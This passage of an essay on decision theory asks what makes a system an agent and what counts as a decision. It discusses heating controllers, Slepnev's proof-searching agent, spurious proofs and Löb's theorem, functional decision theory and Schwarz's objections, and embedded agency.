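Each controller does better with its machine on, whatever the other does. So both machines run, and each controller gets −3. Turning both machines off would be a Pareto improvement, since each would get −2, so the two controllers don't count as one agent. If both had a target of 20, they would leave both machines off, and no other outcome would be better for either.

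This test gives an odd result if electricity use doesn't affect the controllers' payoffs. Each controller then gets −2 when both machines are running. Any change in temperature that brings the room nearer to one target takes it further from the other, so there is no Pareto improvement. The test would therefore count the controllers as one agent even though they have opposite aims, and it would do the same for two chess players who cared only about winning.

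Demski doesn't commit to the test. He also suggests that different decision-points might share a purpose while having different beliefs about what it requires. For example, both controllers might aim at whatever temperature suits the people in the room, but have different evidence about what that temperature is. They would then share a purpose even though one aimed for 22 degrees and the other for 18. He hasn't worked out the details.

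Either version could help explain why the walker who sets her alarm in the evening and the walker who gets up in the morning are a single agent, which most decision theorists take for granted. But we have to identify the decision-points, and which option is favoured at each, before we can ask whether they conflict. An animal's purposes don't pick out its decisions either, since the walker's heartbeat serves many of the same purposes as her choices but isn't a decision.

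### Would the agent approve of the description?

Perhaps we can use a standard for judging decision procedures to choose between descriptions of a system. We can describe almost anything as making decisions, but some of these descriptions might be unstable, because an agent with the goal we attribute to the system would not approve of the way of deciding we attribute to it. The right description might be one on which the system would endorse its own way of deciding.

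Mongin's notion of *reflective coherence* could serve as the standard. An application of a principle is reflectively coherent if you reach the same conclusion whether you apply the principle only to your circumstances or also to the way you applied it. Mongin compares this to a rule in ethics against using means that undermine your end, such as promoting tolerance by killing intolerant people.

The proposal looks promising when applied to the heating controllers. Suppose there is a fair chance that an electrician will replace the heater with an air conditioner. If the learning controller's goal is to keep the room near 20 degrees, it should approve of adding to its log, because otherwise it would never adapt to the new machine. If we attribute the same goal to the fixed-rule controller, it should disapprove of its own rule, because a procedure that could learn would keep the room nearer to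 20. So we have some reason to say that only the learning controller has this goal.

But we reached this verdict by comparing the fixed rule with a procedure that learns, and the fixed-rule controller has no memory to store a log. If its only alternatives were other thresholds, and the electrician were unlikely to come, 19 degrees would be the best threshold available and the controller should endorse it. Whether a system endorses its way of deciding therefore depends on which other ways we count as available to it, which again raises the question of what its options are.

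We also need to exclude empty goals again, because a controller whose only goal is to follow its rule, or which is indifferent to everything, has no reason to disapprove of the rule. Mongin describes routines that pass his test just as easily. A firm could optimise up to some level and, at every higher level, adopt the rule from the level below. The regress then settles immediately, but Mongin says the routine may be grossly inefficient.

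Even with a good list of procedures and a sensible restriction on goals, self-endorsement would at most identify agents who decide in ways they approve of. The professor who accepts invitations and never writes the articles still makes a decision when she accepts, even if she would gladly exchange her way of deciding for a better one.

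## Can a decision be defined as the output of a computation?

A chess program lists its legal moves, estimates how good its position would be after each one, and plays the move with the highest estimate. In 2009 the AI researcher Anna Salamon argued that anyone who wants to build more general machines of this kind should first explain what "could", "would" and "should" mean in a deterministic world that contains the machine. A deterministic chess program will play exactly one move in a given position. If it is going to castle, then the question of what would happen if it moved a pawn is about something that can't happen.

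Salamon thinks it explains nothing to say that the program really faces several options and finds the best one by calculating. The program goes through a single sequence of physical steps, as a river does, and we call some of those steps examining alternatives and one of them moving a piece. We could also run the same procedure on a list of made-up alternatives with made-up payoffs, so we need to know what a useful list has that a made-up one lacks.

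If "could" only expresses ignorance, too many things qualify as options. The program could make the pawn move, in this sense, because nothing it has calculated so far rules that move out. But nothing the walker knows rules out dry weather either, and she can't choose the weather. This reading also suggests that an agent with a complete description of itself would have no alternatives.

Judea Pearl's causal graphs help us interpret "would", because given a graph, we can calculate what follows from an intervention on one variable. But somebody has to choose which variable to intervene on, and Salamon describes three candidates in Newcomb's problem.

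| What we set | Does the prediction change? | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The action** | no | take both boxes |
| **The circuitry that produces the action** | yes, because the predictor examined it | take one box |
| **The result of the computation that the circuitry performs** | yes, because the predictor worked out the same result | take one box |

The last two differ when two agents perform the same computation but neither has examined the other. In that case, only setting the result of the computation changes what both agents do.

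*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an accurate description of a computer contains a great many transistors but no single variable for its action. We could group the transistors into one variable, but we would lose information that might matter, for example if thinking about some options made the machine overheat. Soares and Fallenstein take the set of available actions as given and ask only how to evaluate each one.

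### A program inside a program

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* uses no graph. It models the world as a deterministic computer program that returns a payoff, a number measuring how good the result is. The world program calls a second program, the agent, which returns an action. The agent has access to the source code of both programs, so it isn't missing any information.

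The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I return *a*, the payoff is *u*". It then returns the action in the proved statement with the highest payoff.

Suppose the agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and the payoff is the amount it gets.

1. The agent reads the world program and works out what follows if the call to the agent returns "ten". This proves "if I return ten, the payoff is 10".
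2. In the same way, it proves "if I return five, the payoff is 5". Neither proof depends on how the agent itself works.
3. When the search ends, the agent compares 10 with 5 and returns "ten".
4. The world program receives "ten" and returns 10.

The agent was always going to return "ten", so the statement "If I return five, the payoff is a million" has a false first half. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false first half is true, so we might worry that the agent will prove this one and return "five".

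But if the agent proved that statement, it would return "five" and the payoff would be 5, which would make the statement false. So the agent can't find such a proof as long as its rules of proof never lead to falsehoods. For the same reason, it can't prove early in its search that it won't return "five". If it did, it could prove the statement about a million dollars in another step or two, and it would then return "five".

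We can prove from outside that the agent returns "ten", because we assume that its rules of proof are consistent. The agent can't prove this assumption, because a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. So the agent can have complete information about itself and still compare actions it won't take.

A reader of Slepnev's post remarked that classical decision theory already presupposes some notion of "could", while the post's approach is a step towards explaining one. On this approach, "the agent could return five" means that five is one of the values whose consequences the agent tries to work out. This also gives us a reason not to count dry weather as an option. "If it doesn't rain, the payoff is 10" may be just as easy to prove as a statement about umbrellas, but the agent can't make the weather dry by returning a value.

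### How to choose five dollars over ten

Seemingly minor changes to the agent can make it choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I return five, the payoff is *x*, and if I return ten, the payoff is *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns "five". Otherwise it returns "ten". If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, although the world program is the same as before and it should take the ten.

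The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement "if I return five, the payoff is 5, and if I return ten, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns "five".
3. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't return "ten".
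4. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's own system can prove this, because the reasoning uses only the source code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and returns "five".

The agent's logic contains no mistake, so thinking longer wouldn't help it. It takes the five because it has proved that the ten would be worthless, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Slepnev's agent avoids the problem in this example because it keeps the highest payoff it finds for each action. It will always find the short proof that taking the ten yields 10, and a proof that taking the ten yields 0 wouldn't replace that result.

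Agents that use probabilities have similar trouble. If an agent is certain that it will take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what to expect given that it takes the five. Giving every action at least a small probability avoids this, but the agent can still reason badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly make the worse choice, and will make the better one only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. Making the better choice would mean that the agent was probably damaged, so it may conclude that the better choice is worse.

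Having only true beliefs doesn't help either. Suppose action 1 has a payoff of 1,000 and action 2 has a payoff of 5, but the agent is 99 per cent confident in the statement "if I take action 1, the payoff is 1". It therefore takes action 2, which makes the statement true because its "if" clause is false.

### Repairs

We could have the agent search for short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each action. With two banknotes, the genuine proof is very short. But if the world program needs a long calculation to work out the payoff for taking the ten, a genuine proof has to include that calculation. A spurious proof can skip it, so it may be shorter.

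Checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect an agent from spurious proofs, because they are valid too. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from elsewhere and acts on it only if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can still mislead this agent by giving it a spurious proof.

A more successful repair is the "chicken rule". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A consistent agent never finds such a proof, but the rule still blocks spurious proofs that start by showing that the agent won't take the ten.

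What the agent can still prove about an action may not always be what would really happen. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that we could use the lengths of proofs to pick out what would really happen, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where this seems to fail. In this case, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so would yield 10.

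We can prove that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0, even though nearly everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent and so we would expect a payoff of 10. The agent would take action 1 only if arithmetic had proved "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". If the agent did take action 1, arithmetic could also prove that it does, by following the program. Arithmetic would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and so that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff would be 0.

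One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents who reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. The theorem can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When FairBot plays against itself, a proof that both programs cooperate would lead both to cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they cooperate.

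### One function in several places

Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As *Controlling Constant Programs* explains, the world program calls the agent once on behalf of the predictor and again when the agent chooses. Both calls return the same value, so the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn this idea into a general rule, *functional decision theory*, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. To evaluate an option, an agent supposes that her decision function returns it and considers what follows everywhere that function is computed, including inside a predictor's model of her.

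We can put numbers on the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist assigns the same probability *p* to the other copy cooperating whether this one cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting always looks better by 1. But the copies can't do different things. If we suppose instead that the function they share returns "cooperate" or "defect", cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so we should cooperate.

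Functional decision theorists don't treat every correlation this way. In the example of smoking and the genetic lesion, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that making your decision function output "smoke" doesn't change whether you have the lesion.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Some of his objections are to the theory's advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, just this once. Functional decision theorists would have you refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they predict will refuse. Schwarz considers this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and it is too late to choose not to be.

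He also imagines a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So by functional decision theory he should have the child, although nothing he does now can affect his father.

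One commenter replies that these stories are contradictory if the predictions are perfect, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind. The commenter also argues that people who refuse will still do better on average. Schwarz accepts this for many cases, but thinks a better test is how well people do in the decision problems they face, however those problems came about. Sjölander instead proposes comparing theories by what would happen if we made a whole population follow each one. We could also design an agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit. With that preference, the agent would refuse to pay even if it followed causal decision theory.

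Schwarz also objects that if a function returns "one box", this is as much a mathematical fact as 7 + 5 = 12. To evaluate taking both boxes, we have to suppose that the function returns something it doesn't. Mathematicians also make impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If we suppose that the function returns "both boxes", we can therefore conclude that the closed box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars.

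If we suppose that the function returns something different in this problem, it is also unclear what else we should change, such as what it returns in other problems. If those outputs change too, an option could look good because of the benefits of choosing differently in another problem. Schwarz asks why we shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of person who takes one box". Some possible people are of that kind and others aren't, so supposing that I am, or that I'm not, doesn't involve supposing something impossible.

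Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no fully satisfactory account of these suppositions exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their opponents face the same difficulty, because causal decision theorists imagine the agent doing something different while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that if we imagine someone taking one box, we also imagine her decision function returning "one box". But in *Why would you do that?* he admits to worrying about how causal decision theorists should spell out "if you were to choose A". So causal decision theorists also have a supposition to explain, though theirs is an ordinary one rather than the impossible one that functional decision theorists need.

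### Making bad outcomes contradictory

Soares thinks the point of deciding is to make the other actions impossible. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes Soares as claiming that we write algorithms to compare outcomes so that "it is contradictory for the algorithm to output a suboptimal action". For example, Slepnev's agent could not take the five without contradicting its source code.

Suppose a host predicts perfectly what her guests will eat, and serves only dishes they will finish. One guest hates liver. If he finds liver on his plate, he can infer that he is going to eat it. But if he would refuse it even then, serving it to him would contradict the setup, so the host never does.

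This is a helpful way to compare possible guests, but it is harder to see how a particular guest could use it. If he is a deterministic system, then either he was always going to refuse liver or he was always going to eat it, so he doesn't make either outcome impossible at dinner. Perhaps we should instead imagine a programmer who has written everything in a world except the agent. Either output is consistent with what she has written so far, and writing the agent excludes one of them. But this explains the agent's decision by appealing to the programmer's.

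Also, every deterministic program makes all but one of its outputs contradictory. The fixed-rule heating controller can't leave its switch off at 18 degrees without contradicting its rule. Slepnev's agent differs in that it excludes outputs because they lead to lower payoffs. So Soares's idea can distinguish decisions from other outputs only if we know what makes an outcome bad.

### Discovering which world you are in

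*Decisions are not about changing the world* draws a more deflationary conclusion from determinism, that what we experience as making a decision is really learning which of the possible worlds we live in. It compares us to passengers in a car, holding a toy steering wheel. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there is a world where you take one box and get a million dollars and a world where you take both and get a thousand, but no world where you take both and get more.

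This avoids supposing anything impossible and can give clear answers to complicated problems. Suppose a woman's house has a 10 per cent chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether it has them. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is free of termites and she would pay, or if it has termites and she wouldn't.

| | Termites (0.1) | No termites (0.9) | Average loss |
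|---|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| **She wouldn't pay** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

The worlds in which she wouldn't pay are better on average. A letter would be bad news for her, but paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

A commenter on the post objects that real steering wheels turn real cars, and that people, animals and some machines steer towards what they want. The author replies that physics contains no "top-down causation" of this kind, and that things seem less like agents the more we know about them.

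But the analogy of the passenger's toy wheel doesn't explain deliberation. Suppose the woman spends an hour comparing the two rows before concluding that she won't pay. If she had merely discovered something about herself, as she might discover her blood group, it would be unclear why the comparison helped. She could also learn what she was going to do from a perfectly reliable fortune-teller, but we wouldn't call that deciding. The author accepts that a "built-in algorithm" makes us behave as if we were choosing. We want to understand that algorithm, because it compares the outcomes and its result affects what she does.

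Slepnev's agent doesn't first discover that it will return "ten" and then return it. A program that returned whatever it predicted it would return would be right whatever it returned. The table also sorts worlds by whether the woman would pay. We could instead sort them by whether the house has termites, and the worlds without termites would be far better, but she wouldn't be deciding anything by learning that she lived in one of them.

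### Which machine is running the algorithm?

Slepnev replaces the unexplained act with "this algorithm returns *a*", but his world program still returns a payoff. He originally called that program "utility", and one reader suggested that it defines the agent's preferences. If the world program returned only a description of what happened, the agent could still prove that returning "five" leads to its having a five-dollar note, but it would have no reason to return one value rather than another.

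We also need to say whether "computation" means a function or an algorithm. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs. Once the learning controller has enough data, it computes the same function from temperatures to switch positions as the fixed-rule controller. If a decision is the output of any function, both controllers make decisions. If it has to be the output of an algorithm that works out what each output would lead to and returns the one with the best result, only the learning controller makes them. It uses its estimates much as Slepnev's agent uses its proofs.

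The learning controller can make a version of the five-dollar mistake. Suppose its only entries with the switch on come from a night when the power had failed, so the room cooled by 1 degree every half hour, as it does with the switch off. Its estimates for on and off are then equal, so it leaves the switch off. It never collects the entries that would correct its estimate for on, and the room stays cold.

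Functions also cause a problem when we ask what else would change if an output were different. Suppose the two controllers are in neighbouring rooms, both at 18 degrees. The learning controller is going to turn its heater on, and we ask what would happen if it returned "off" instead. If functional decision theorists count two devices as sharing a function whenever their outputs always match, we should suppose that the fixed-rule controller would return "off" too. But the fixed-rule controller stores the number 19, which doesn't depend on the learning controller's estimates. So matching outputs can't be enough. If we require the same program instead, two programs that differ only in the order of their instructions might not count as making the same decision.

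Slepnev's world program contains a line that calls the agent, so we know where the agent is. Physical objects such as rooms and wires have no such line to identify the agent. Demski and Garrabrant contrast a video game player, who affects the game only through the controller, with an agent who is part of the world she is trying to change. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. The agent within the world has no such list of possible actions, and anything she does is itself an event in that world.

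The boundary can be unclear even in machines. Soares and Fallenstein mention an experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The heating controllers are simpler, but each chip also warms the room slightly with the heat it gives off while calculating. We call the signal to the switch an output and the heat a side effect because we know the engineer's design.

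Since any physical process can be interpreted in rival ways, someone might claim to find Slepnev's agent in the jostling molecules of a stone. We can reasonably reply that they would need a new dictionary entry to translate each step, so the calculation would be in the dictionary rather than the stone. That reply doesn't help with ordinary faults. Suppose the fixed-rule controller's chip fails to turn on the heater in a cold room once in every thousand readings. We could describe the chip as running "on below 19" with an occasional error, or as correctly running a slightly random rule. Under the first description, the algorithm returned "on" in those cases but the hardware failed to carry it out, whereas under the second it returned "off".
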